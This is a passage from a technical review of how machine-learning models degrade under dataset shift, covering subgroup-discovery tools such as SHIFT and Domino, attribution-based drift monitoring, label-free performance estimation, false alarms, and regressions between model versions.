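$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[w(x)\,(\text{actual loss} - g(x))\bigr]$$

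The second term corrects the regression's mistakes. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that hospital A's model makes 14 errors per 100 patients, for routine and complex patients alike. The first term is then 14. Among A's 80 routine patients, each weighted 0.5, the true rate is 4 percentage points lower than assumed, so the correction is 80 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −1.6 errors. Among the 20 complex patients, each weighted 3, the rate is 16 points higher, so the correction is 20 × 3 × 0.16 = 9.6. The total is 14 − 1.6 + 9.6 = 22, the correct answer. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average out to zero within each group, and the total is again 22.

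So for each factor, the analyst needs to get only the regression or the weights right. In simulations where one of them was wrong, the combined estimate was as accurate as the method that used only the correct one. When both were wrong, its errors were significantly larger.

Feng and colleagues use the same mathematics to compute confidence intervals. In their simulations, as the datasets grew, the 90% intervals from corrected estimates came to contain the true value about 90% of the time, while those from uncorrected estimates did not. For the readmission model, the intervals showed that 3,750 cases from each population were too few to tell which of the two leading diagnoses mattered more. These intervals account for the error from having a limited number of cases, but not for the error from a missing variable or a wrong causal order.

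## Finding which groups of cases got worse and which variables are responsible

Dividing up an average drop does not show whom it affects. Take the earlier example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital (A) and 83% at another (B), and suppose that one patient in ten at each is on dialysis. The two-point drop could look like this:

| Patients | Number at each hospital | Right at A | Right at B |
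|---|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 100 | 85 (85%) | 56 (56%) |
| Others | 900 | 765 (85%) | 774 (86%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 830 (83%) |

The model's accuracy fell 29 points for dialysis patients and rose one point for everyone else. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, warn that people who monitor only overall performance may not notice changes like this.

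An analyst who suspects that a model got worse for dialysis patients can check that group directly. Without a suspected group, the analyst has many to search. Combining answers from two variables at a time gives 760 groups for just 20 yes-or-no variables. Image datasets may also lack labels for the trait that matters.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Several programs search for such groups automatically. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, uses the activations in a neural network's last hidden layer, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. It places a "spotlight" over one region and gives each case $i$ a weight $k_i$, which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further out. It then moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

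$$\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst case. On a model that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, one spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish. The model had learned from English sentences and consistently classified the Spanish reviews as negative. Reading the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this, because almost all of those had wrong labels.

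Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also describes the groups it finds. It represents pictures and phrases in a common space, groups pictures with similar content and similar errors, and looks up the phrases closest to each group. The team built 1,235 test problems in which they knew where the model failed. Domino found the failing group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

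*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared Domino and Spotlight on an ordinary network that classifies birds. For each known failure, the comparison used the ten most typical pictures from each program's best-matching group. On average, 53% of Domino's pictures belonged to the known failing group, but only 5% of Spotlight's did. Spotlight searches only for high losses, so it may mix several kinds of failure.

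### Why finding a group does not explain it

Both programs look for groups in which a model is often wrong, but the model may not have become worse on those groups. A model that is wrong on 40% of a group's cases today may have had the same error rate last year. To find out whether it became worse, the analyst has to measure the group's error rate in the older data.

Even when a group got worse, the cause may be unclear. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test problems around three common causes of failure: the group is rare in the training data, it lacks a cue that the model relies on, or many of its labels are wrong. More training examples could help a rare group but would help little if the new examples were mislabeled too.

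A group's name can also suggest the wrong cause for its worse results. Models that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays often rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen et al., 2024) points out that this shortcut can explain a gap in performance between men and women. If women with collapsed lungs are less likely than men to have a drain in the X-ray, the model will miss the condition more often in women, even though sex itself plays no part.

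Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for groups in the results of a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups they found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded traits such as age and sex. They could not fully explain several of the groups. Two had similar recorded traits, but the share of enlarged hearts the model detected differed by 24 percentage points between them.

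The worst group is less informative than it seems because the search used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The model predicted "enlarged" for nearly everyone in this group, and about four in ten of them did not have the condition, so the group mainly shows that many of the model's positive predictions are wrong.

People can also misread groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs on which an object detector had failed to 15 people, and asked them to describe where it fails. The researchers then tested each description on other photographs that fitted it. People were right more often with groups from Domino or a similar program than with random samples of errors. But a description that fitted more of a group's photographs was not significantly more likely to be right. For example, every photograph in a group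 may show a snowy street even though the detector works well on most snowy streets. Different people often described the same group differently.

### Testing for a harmed group

SHIFT, developed by Singh and colleagues, looks for groups of cases where a model's accuracy fell, then for variables that account for the drop. The user first chooses the smallest group worth finding, such as 5% of patients, and the largest loss of accuracy to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points. In medicine, even a loss of one or two points may matter. Singh and colleagues recommend that the smallest group contain at least 100 cases, so a 5% minimum requires about 2,000 cases in total.

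SHIFT next tests whether covariate shift or outcome shift has harmed any sufficiently large group by more than the tolerance. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the source data and $Z_1(x)$ its expected loss on the same input in the target data. For a group $G$, the harm from outcome shift is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Z_1(x) - Z_0(x) \mid x \in G]$$

and the harm from covariate shift is

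$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Z_0(x) \mid x \in G] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[Z_0(x) \mid x \in G]$$

In the earlier example of routine and complex patients, the outcome shift lowered the model's performance by 20 points on complex patients but not on routine patients. The covariate shift lowered performance across all patients combined, but not within either type. Because the two shifts can lower performance in different groups, SHIFT tests them separately.

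A search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is right for 85% of patients of every kind, and an analyst sorts patients into 200 groups of 100 by something irrelevant, such as their record numbers. The model's accuracy in the worst group will probably be about 75%. If the analyst then tests that group on the same patients, the result may look significant even though nothing is wrong.

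One remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more groups. *meval* (2025) presents a toolbox that uses such a correction. With 200 groups, the most extreme result counts only if it would arise by chance less than once in 4,000 tests, instead of the usual once in 20.

SHIFT uses sample splitting instead. The analyst randomly divides the data in two and uses one part to train models of the loss and pick the group whose performance seems to have dropped most. The analyst then tests that group on the other part, which had no influence on the choice. A group that looked bad only by chance will usually look normal there. Splitting leaves fewer cases for the test, and if the first part leads the analyst to the wrong group, the test may miss a real drop in performance.

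### Testing which variables account for the harm

If SHIFT finds a harmed group, it tries to reproduce the harm by changing only one or a few variables. For covariate shift, it changes the chosen variables' frequencies in the source data to match the target data, without changing how the other variables depend on them. For outcome shift, it predicts the target outcomes using only the chosen variables and the outcome probability each case would have had in the source data.

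SHIFT then tests whether any large enough group has more harm left over than the tolerance. Suppose the error rate for complex patients rose by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is 5. If a change in how age relates to the outcome reproduces 17 of those points, only 3 remain, and SHIFT flags age as a possible explanation. If a change involving blood pressure reproduces 6, then 14 remain, and with enough data SHIFT rejects blood pressure as an explanation.

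This procedure needs no causal graph, but it considers only these two kinds of change. If no variable passes, the analyst has to try larger sets of variables or other kinds of change.

### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on Nebraska's census data to predict who has public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 percentage points lower in Louisiana. SHIFT detected that covariate shift and outcome shift had each lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in some group. The group it found for outcome shift made up 50.6% of the people in the Louisiana data, and the model's accuracy for them was 19.4 points lower than in Nebraska. In SHIFT's output, the affected people were those who were unemployed or had parents outside the labour force.

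The researchers had sorted the 34 variables into five categories, and SHIFT flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both shifts. That is a broad answer to a question about half the population, since the category contains 15 variables, including age, sex, marital status and citizenship. It also doesn't identify what caused the shifts. One likely cause is a difference in access to Medicaid, a public insurance programme. By 2018, the year of the data, Louisiana had extended it to more adults on low incomes, while Nebraska had not. No variable recorded this policy, but demographics could partly serve as a proxy for it.

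The team then used data on 2,000 people from Louisiana to update the model in three ways. The first, targeted update changed predictions only for the group that SHIFT had found, using the old prediction and the demographic variables. The second retrained the model for everyone on all variables. The third also applied to everyone but used only employment variables, which another method had flagged. The table gives each model's AUROC in percent on 2,440 other people, with 95% intervals.

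| Model | Everyone | Group harmed by the move | Group on which full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | |
| Full retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Employment variables only | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

The targeted update clearly improved on the original model. Its 1.8-point lead over full retraining is less certain because the intervals overlap, although overlap does not prove that the two are equally good. A direct test of the difference would be more precise because both models made predictions for the same people, but Singh and colleagues report only the separate intervals.

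The two updates did almost equally well in the harmed group. The difference between them is largest in the last column, where full retraining scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. However, the team had used SHIFT to find that group because full retraining harmed it, and the table includes no group chosen because the targeted update did badly on it. The intervals in that column are also wide and overlap. The study shows that a targeted update can match full retraining, but not that it is better.

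### A count of emergency visits

In the second study, a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days became 6.1 points less accurate when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT found a more specific cause than in the first study, a covariate shift that harmed a group making up 41.8% of the patients at the new hospital. Accuracy for this group was 15.4 points lower.

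SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly for both kinds of shift. This variable also had the most influence on the model's predictions. Singh and colleagues suspected that its definition had changed, because a recording change, like the music-streaming service's missing records, can look like both shifts at once. They found that the two hospitals had extracted the variable from their records differently. After the team corrected the extraction, the covariate-shift test no longer detected significant harm.

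That is good evidence that the extraction mattered, but a harm that is no longer statistically significant may not be zero. The researchers do not report how much accuracy the correction recovered or whether the harm from outcome shift remained.

The paper's appendix offers another explanation for the model's poor results on patients with many emergency visits: people at the safety-net hospital go to emergency departments for different reasons. This may also be true, but it would call for a different repair. Leest and colleagues point out that a change in the population may require retraining or recalibration, while a recording fault requires repairing the data pipeline. SHIFT's result fitted both explanations, and the team found the recording difference only because they looked at how the data had been extracted.

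### Missed groups and surplus variables

SHIFT can miss harm to small groups. In one simulation, an outcome shift harmed a group containing 7.8% of the cases, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the harm in 56% of the trials (interval 42% to 70%), compared with 26% and 6% for two older tests. A failure to find a harmed group is therefore weak evidence that no small group was harmed.

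SHIFT can also detect harm without correctly identifying the affected group. In a similar simulation with a covariate shift, it detected the harm in 94% of trials but recovered the true group with an accuracy of only 41.9%. Users of a real model would not notice this error, because they don't know the true group.

When SHIFT tests variables, by contrast, too little data can make it flag too many. It flags a variable when the test fails to reject it, which may happen only because there were too few cases to rule it out. With very little data, SHIFT would flag almost every variable. Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that their covariate-shift tests were likely to flag more variables than necessary. They argue that this can be acceptable if missing a possible repair is worse than following a false lead.

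With a higher tolerance, SHIFT reports fewer harmed groups, but a variable passes more easily as an explanation because it can leave more of the harm unexplained.

If the true explanation is among those SHIFT considers, then with enough data SHIFT will wrongly reject that explanation at most 5% of the time. This guarantee does not limit how many false explanations it flags alongside the true one. SHIFT's charts show a p-value as the strength of each flag, but a high p-value does not mean that the variable accounts for a large share of the harm. A person still has to check the flagged variables against the records, as the team did with the emergency visits.

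### Newer methods, text and images

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a method that searches directly for groups in which two populations differ. In its simulations, the method recovered the planted group with high precision when the difference was strong, while two ordinary searches for unusual groups did poorly in every setting. This supports searching for the change directly instead of first collecting groups with many errors. An analyst could apply the method to performance by comparing a model's losses in the two populations.

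ShapShift, by Bewley and colleagues, also identifies groups of cases, but it explains only changes in a model's predictions. It attributed most of the fall in the breast-tumour model's average prediction to an increase in cases with low scores on a measure of structures in the cell nucleus. This could help a hospital understand why it is getting fewer positive results, but it wouldn't show whether those results have become less accurate.

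SHIFT is mainly for tables of meaningful variables, but Singh and colleagues also tried it on a model that detects toxic online comments. The model was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women than on others. Using SHIFT, they found evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in a group of at least 5% of the comments. Each comment was represented by 768 numbers with no individual meaning, so testing them one by one would not have explained the drop. The team used a language model to help compare the comments and found that those in the affected group discussed politics, race and identity more often. They did not test whether these topics caused the errors.

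Concept bottleneck models could supply variables for text and images. They first predict concepts that people can understand and then use only those concepts to reach an answer. Konforti and colleagues' program, CB-SLICE, groups such a model's errors by the concepts behind them. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group in which the model had misread a 3 as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. In another group, the model had read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum, because nearly all pairs of ones in its training data were red and the pairs in this group were not.

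Fixing those two errors requires different training examples, and a list of wrong answers would not have distinguished them. But the method needs complete and accurate concept labels and a model built around them. It also explains errors in only one dataset at a time, so an analyst would have to apply it to both source and target data and compare the results to explain a change in performance.

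## Monitoring a deployed model through its explanations

To find out which cases a model now handles worse, a team needs the true outcomes of recent cases, which often arrive late. A bank may learn only months after granting a loan that the borrower has defaulted. Leest and colleagues add that fraud may be discovered only after a customer reports it or an investigation finds it, and that a streaming service has to wait through a period of inactivity before it can count a customer as lost. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

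In the meantime, engineers usually watch for changes in the inputs, although these changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Explanation methods can narrow the search to input changes that affect the model. A team can track three quantities over time, which are easy to confuse because Shapley values can divide up each of them.

| Quantity | Needs labels? | What a change in it means |
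|---|---|---|
| Each variable's share of the loss | Yes | The variable now adds more or less to the model's errors |
| Each variable's share of the predictions | No | The inputs have changed in a way that affects the model's output |
| The average prediction | No | The model now predicts higher or lower values overall |

### Dividing the loss among the variables

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, presented a program that computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. It can explain a prediction, but it can also explain the loss on a case with a known outcome:

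$$\ell(y, f(x)) = \ell_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the expected loss before the model has any information about the case, and $\phi_j$ is the share of variable $j$. The share is negative if the variable brought the prediction closer to the truth and positive if it pushed the prediction away. Plotting the average of $\phi_j$ over recent cases gives one chart per variable.

The team tried this on a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. Their records covered 147,000 procedures over four years. They trained the model on the first year and treated the other three as a mock deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the change, but the chart for room 6 shifted abruptly when the swap began.

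For example, suppose the average squared error is 2,000 and normally varies by about 100 from month to month. If 2% of procedures take place in room 6 and the swap adds 1,000 to the squared error of each, the overall average rises by only 20, which is too little to notice. But if the average loss share of the room 6 variable normally varies by only 2, a rise of 20 is obvious.

Two other charts are better evidence because they revealed problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. The loss share for general anaesthesia spiked early in the mock deployment, and the team traced the spike to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records. The variable for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first reduced the model's error, then became less useful and eventually increased the error. New technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the condition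 took. This was an outcome shift, since the same recorded diagnosis was now associated with a different duration.

The charts showed which variables were involved, but the team still had to find out why. A hospital would also have trouble watching a chart for each of the model's 2,185 variables. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 109 would give one at every check. The trend for atrial fibrillation was far too strong to be one of these, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Labels were also unusually quick to obtain here, because a procedure's duration is known as soon as it ends. For a loan model, the same charts would lag by months.

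### Tracking the attributions of predictions

A team without labels can still compute how much each variable contributes to each prediction. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as the statistical distance $d$ between a model's attributions on old and new data:

$$d\bigl(\mathcal{S}(f, X^{\text{old}}),\ \mathcal{S}(f, X^{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{S}(f, X)$ is the collection of attributions for all cases in $X$. To detect a shift, they compute attributions for old cases that the model did not train on and for new cases. They then train a classifier on half of these attributions to tell old cases from new ones, and test it on the other half. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell them apart. Their classifier is linear, so its weights indicate which variables' attributions have changed.

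This detector ignores changes in variables that the model doesn't use. In a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of variable $j$ is $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $a_j$ is its weight and $\mu_j$ its average in the old data. If a readmission score gives no weight to bed number, that variable's attribution stays at zero even if the hospital renumbers every bed. In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted an irrelevant variable by one standard deviation. A test of the inputs detected the change, while tests of the predictions and attributions correctly did not.

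The detector can also respond to changes that do not appear in any single variable's distribution. In another simulation, a model learned to predict the product of two variables, whose correlation then rose from 0 to 0.2. Each variable's distribution stayed the same, so testing them separately found no change, but their attributions clearly differed. This is because each variable's attribution is roughly half the product $x_1x_2$, whose average rose from 0 to 0.2. The average prediction would also have revealed the shift, but not which variables were involved.

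Monitoring attributions can reveal changes in a model's inputs that cancel out in its predictions. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two variables, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and the two then exchange ranges. This changes the distribution of the attributions but not that of the predictions. The example also shows a weakness of the method. The true outcome is still the sum of the two variables, so the model is as accurate as before, and an alarm would lead someone to investigate a decline that hasn't happened.

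They also tested the detector on census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes. By 2018, the attributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the change. These comparisons show how differently the model's inputs affect its output in each place, but the researchers state that their method can't predict a loss of performance.

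Amazon and Google both offer attribution monitoring in their commercial machine-learning services. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a decline in performance. A model may also be robust to a change in an important variable, and some attribution methods are sensitive to small disturbances in the data.

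### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model to predict which patients at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department would need admission. They trained it on 40,309 attendances from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then tested it on 37,367 later attendances, mostly from before the pandemic, and on 4,726 from the pandemic's first weeks. The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% interval 0.852 to 0.859) on the first test set to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837) on the second.

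By contrast, average precision, which summarises how many of the predicted admissions are correct, rose during the pandemic. A larger share of patients needed admission, so a prediction of "admit" was more likely to be right. The model itself had not improved, and when the team set it to find 75% of the true admissions in both periods, it wrongly predicted admission more often during the pandemic for patients who went home.

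The higher admission rate also affected the attributions, because a patient's attributions add up to the predicted risk. The team therefore tracked each variable's share of the total:

$$\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

Breathing rate, mode of arrival and a category assigned at triage had the largest increases in their share of influence on the predictions. Mode of arrival became more influential because fewer people were walking in and those who came by ambulance were generally sicker. Its share stayed higher until the data ended in April 2020, while the other two shares fell again.

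These shares must add up to 100%, so one variable's share can fall simply because another variable's contribution has grown. If three variables contribute 10, 5 and 5 points, their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the first contribution doubles, the other two shares drop to about 17% each, even though those variables contribute as many points as before. This may partly explain why the share attributed to patients' other illnesses declined during the pandemic.

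Duckworth and colleagues suggest that changes in features' shares of importance could prompt retraining before performance drops. The timing offers some support, because patients' behaviour and the department's procedures were already changing in the first weeks of March 2020, when the AUROC had not yet fallen detectably. However, breathing rate had also gained importance in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, and the model's performance stayed stable then. A team that retrained at every such peak would have retrained in December for no benefit. The study also couldn't establish whether a covariate shift or an outcome shift caused the drop in performance.

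### Explaining a change in the average prediction

The average prediction is the simplest quantity to track. Bewley and colleagues used a method called ShapShift to explain why a breast-tumour model's predictions fell. ShapShift attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in how often cases meet certain conditions.

Suppose a decision tree predicts readmission by first splitting patients by whether they have been admitted before. For those who haven't, the predicted risk is 10%. The tree splits the rest by age, predicting 40% for patients over 75 and 20% for the others. In the old data, 30% of patients had an earlier admission, and half of those were over 75. In the new data, 50% had an earlier admission, and 70% of those were over 75.

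| Share with an earlier admission | Share of those who are over 75 | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Old (30%) | Old (50%) | 16% |
| New (50%) | Old (50%) | 20% |
| Old (30%) | New (70%) | 17.2% |
| New (50%) | New (70%) | 22% |

Earlier admissions add 4 points if they change first and 4.8 if they change second, so their Shapley value is 4.4. Age adds 1.2 points if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, so its value is 1.6. Together they account for the full 6-point rise, because a single tree's average prediction depends only on these shares.

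A random forest's predictions can change within a group that one of its trees treats as uniform. Suppose the tree above belongs to a forest whose average prediction for patients over 75 with an earlier admission rises from 40% to 42%, perhaps because the new patients in that group have more illnesses. The forest's overall average prediction then rises by 6.7 points. ShapShift treats changes within groups as one more factor. Here that factor accounts for about 0.5 points, so ShapShift reports 7% of the shift as unexplained.

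For other models, such as neural networks, ShapShift trains a decision tree, called a surrogate, to approximate the model's predictions. It grows the tree to minimize the part of the shift left unexplained. For a network that predicts diabetes, an ordinary surrogate with ten groups left 73% of the shift unexplained, while one grown this way left 8.1%. But a surrogate can attribute the shift to a variable the network doesn't use if that variable is correlated with one it does use.

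In a test on 250 shifts between American states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. But the researchers trained each model on data from both sides of the shift, whereas a deployed model has usually been trained only on the older data. Its predictions for unfamiliar cases may vary more within groups, so the unexplained part could be larger in practice. ShapShift always reports this part, so users would at least know when an explanation is incomplete.

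A model's average prediction can change while the model remains accurate. If a hospital starts to receive sicker patients, a good model's average predicted risk should rise. To learn whether the new predictions are accurate, a team needs either labels or an assumption that can replace them.

### Estimating performance without labels

Accuracy is often estimated before outcomes are known by assuming that the model's probabilities are still calibrated on the new data. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its predictions for 60 patients and 70% confident for another 40. If those probabilities are calibrated, it should be correct for 54 of the first group and 28 of the second, for an estimated accuracy of 82%. If the model is overconfident on the new data, the estimate will be too high.

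*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that makes such estimates using several measures of confidence. It is mainly for medical images taken under different conditions, such as with another scanner. A hospital could use it alongside ordinary validation to check whether a model is likely to meet its acceptance criteria on local images.

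When a deployed model becomes overconfident, its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore also uses predictions from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Its method, FRAP, adjusts the foundation model's confidence to match the deployed model's, combines the two sets of predictions, and uses the deployed model's agreement with the combination as the estimate of performance. This gave substantially better estimates than earlier methods across varied datasets. FRAP should help most when the two models make different mistakes, because it counts shared mistakes as agreement.

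Decker and colleagues estimate the change in performance and divide it among the input variables. Their method, XPE, uses optimal transport to match each new case with the old case it most resembles, and assumes that both have the same outcome. For example, it might match a new patient aged 70 with a temperature of 38.5 °C to an earlier one aged 70 with a temperature of 37.5 °C, who had no infection. The model predicted a 10% risk of infection for the earlier patient and predicts 40% for the new one. Assuming that the new patient has no infection either, XPE estimates that the squared error has risen from 0.01 to 0.16, and attributes the whole increase to temperature because the ages are the same. When both age and temperature differ, it uses Shapley values to divide the increase between them.

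If many patients show the same pattern, a faulty thermometer is one possible cause, and the hospital can check it without waiting for outcomes. But if patients really have more fevers, more of them probably have infections, and the assumption that outcomes stay the same is wrong. Optimal transport failed for this reason in the streaming-service simulation when customers' behaviour had changed, and reweighting failed when the records were faulty. To choose an estimate, a team has to know roughly what kind of change has happened, which is often what it is trying to find out.

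### Why a pure outcome shift stays invisible

Attributions of predictions can't change when the model and its inputs stay the same, as in the earlier example of the wards that lost nurses. The label-free estimates of performance also fail in that example.

Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of relapse and therefore predicts that none of them will relapse. At first, 100 do. After the nurses have left, 200 of the next 1,000 patients relapse, although their records are identical to those of the first group. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, but the average prediction is still 10%, so the confidence-based estimate of accuracy is still 90%. Reweighting gives every old case a weight of 1 because the inputs haven't changed, and optimal transport matches each new patient to an identical old one, so neither method can detect the decline. A foundation model given the same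 records wouldn't help either.

No method can avoid this limitation, because the unlabelled data are the same whether 100 or 200 patients relapse. Decker and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can reliably estimate performance without labels if any kind of shift is possible. Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, which can't be fully verified from the unlabelled data.

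The 2023 version of the work on explanation shift states that the method can't detect a pure outcome shift for a single fixed model. In the earlier version, *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) report that attributions do detect such a shift, which they call a "posterior shift". But they compared two models, one trained on the old outcomes and one on the new, and training the second model requires new labels.

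Real outcome shifts often come with changes in the inputs, as in the pandemic, so an attribution monitor may still give a warning. To detect shifts without such changes, a team needs at least some labels. Sometimes the outcomes exist but nobody has collected them, and a small random sample can be enough. If a model used to be wrong in 10% of cases, the error rate in 200 checked cases has a standard error of about 2 points, so a rise to 20% would be easy to detect. Once labels are available, charts of the loss can show which variable is involved, as they did for atrial fibrillation.

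### Whether explanations stay faithful as the data change

Monitoring a model through its explanations also assumes that they continue to describe the model correctly. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested this on a public set of card transactions. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, a model that flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest, on the first 60% and divided the remainder into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each.

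Ozechi tested faithfulness by replacing the explanation's five top-ranked variables with their typical values and measuring how much the model's score changed. For the fixed model, the average change fell from 3.49% of the score in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. Ozechi concludes that explanations become less faithful as data drift.

The figures don't establish that. Importance also became slightly more spread out across variables, with the top five's share falling from 18% to 17%. If the model had come to rely on more variables, replacing five of them would have less effect even if the explanations were perfectly faithful. More importantly, a model trained only on the last period also scored lower in that period than in the first (2.89% against 3.06%). Distance from the training data can't explain that decline, since the model was trained on those transactions.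 The test may simply produce lower scores on the later transactions.

Ozechi also applied the original model's explanations to models retrained on newer data. Replacing the variables that the old explanations ranked highest changed the new models' scores only 72% to 77% as much as replacing the variables that fresh explanations ranked highest. This gap did not widen over time. The old explanations were still far better than choosing variables at random, but a team that updates its model should compute new explanations. The study covers one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

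### Combining monitors and living with false alarms

Since each monitor misses some changes, a team might run several and investigate when any of them raises an alarm. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) combine four: a test of whether the joint distribution of the inputs has changed, a confidence-based estimate of performance, a list of the variables with the largest average attributions, and a similar list from a surrogate decision tree. They trained two types of model on survey, credit, crime and artificial data, then distorted the test data by adding noise or by rescaling and shifting the variables. They also included a natural shift in household spending, from 2017–19 to 2020.

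The attribution lists could be misleadingly stable. On the artificial data, noise lowered a random forest's AUROC from 94.7% to 84.6%, yet the five variables with the largest attributions stayed the same, in the same order. This is good evidence against relying on a ranking but weaker evidence against attributions themselves, because a top-five list discards most of the information in them. The classifier of Mougan and colleagues might have detected a change that the list did not show.

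In another test, a model predicted reoffending among American defendants in the COMPAS dataset. Noise in age and race raised the share of people it wrongly flagged from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the noise was added, so an auditor who looked only at that list would have missed serious harm to both groups. But measuring these error rates requires labels, so the label-free system could not have reported them either.

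The combined system gave an alarm in all 22 test settings, including some where the model's performance had hardly changed. A forest trained on the spending survey had an AUROC of 87.00% before the noise and 86.99% after it. The surrogate tree was especially unstable here, with large changes in its top-five list. All 22 settings contained a shift, so a detector that always gives an alarm would have achieved the same result. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach risks false alarms and that tests without drift are still needed.

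Combining monitors makes false alarms more common. If each of four independent monitors has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. That is nearly ten false alarms a year, instead of two or three from a single monitor. Suppose performance drops in two weeks of the year and the system detects 90% of such drops. About five alarms in six would be false, and staff might soon stop investigating alarms.

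Large datasets add to the problem, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. In Ozechi's transaction data, between 54% and 70% of the 376 variables changed significantly in each period. An alarm for significant input changes would have gone off in every period, but a separate model trained on fraud labels showed no significant loss of performance in any period.

A team can measure its false-alarm rate by running the monitors on past periods when it knows performance was stable, then raise the thresholds until the rate is tolerable. It can also wait for alarms in two consecutive weeks before acting. With the four monitors above, that would reduce the false alarms to about two a year if the weeks were independent, but it would delay the response by a week. Seasonal changes last longer than two weeks, so they can still cause false alarms. To recognise a winter peak in the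 importance of breathing rate as normal, the Southampton team would have needed records from earlier winters, and its records contained only one.

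## Comparing two versions of a model

Monitoring tracks a fixed model as its data change. When the model itself changes, an evaluator who still has the old version can run both versions on the same cases.

### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 780 | 40 | 820 |
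| Old version wrong | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 82% to 87%, but the new version fails on 40 questions that the old one answered correctly. Each of these failures is called a regression (unrelated to the statistical method) or a negative flip. The new version also fixes 90 of the old version's errors, for a net gain of 50 right answers. The same gain could come from 50 fixes and no regressions, or from 150 fixes and 100 regressions.

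Published regression rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all cases, which gives 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 4.9%. The gap is wider when the old version is less accurate. If it was right on only 200 of the 1,000 questions and the new version fails on 100 of those, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

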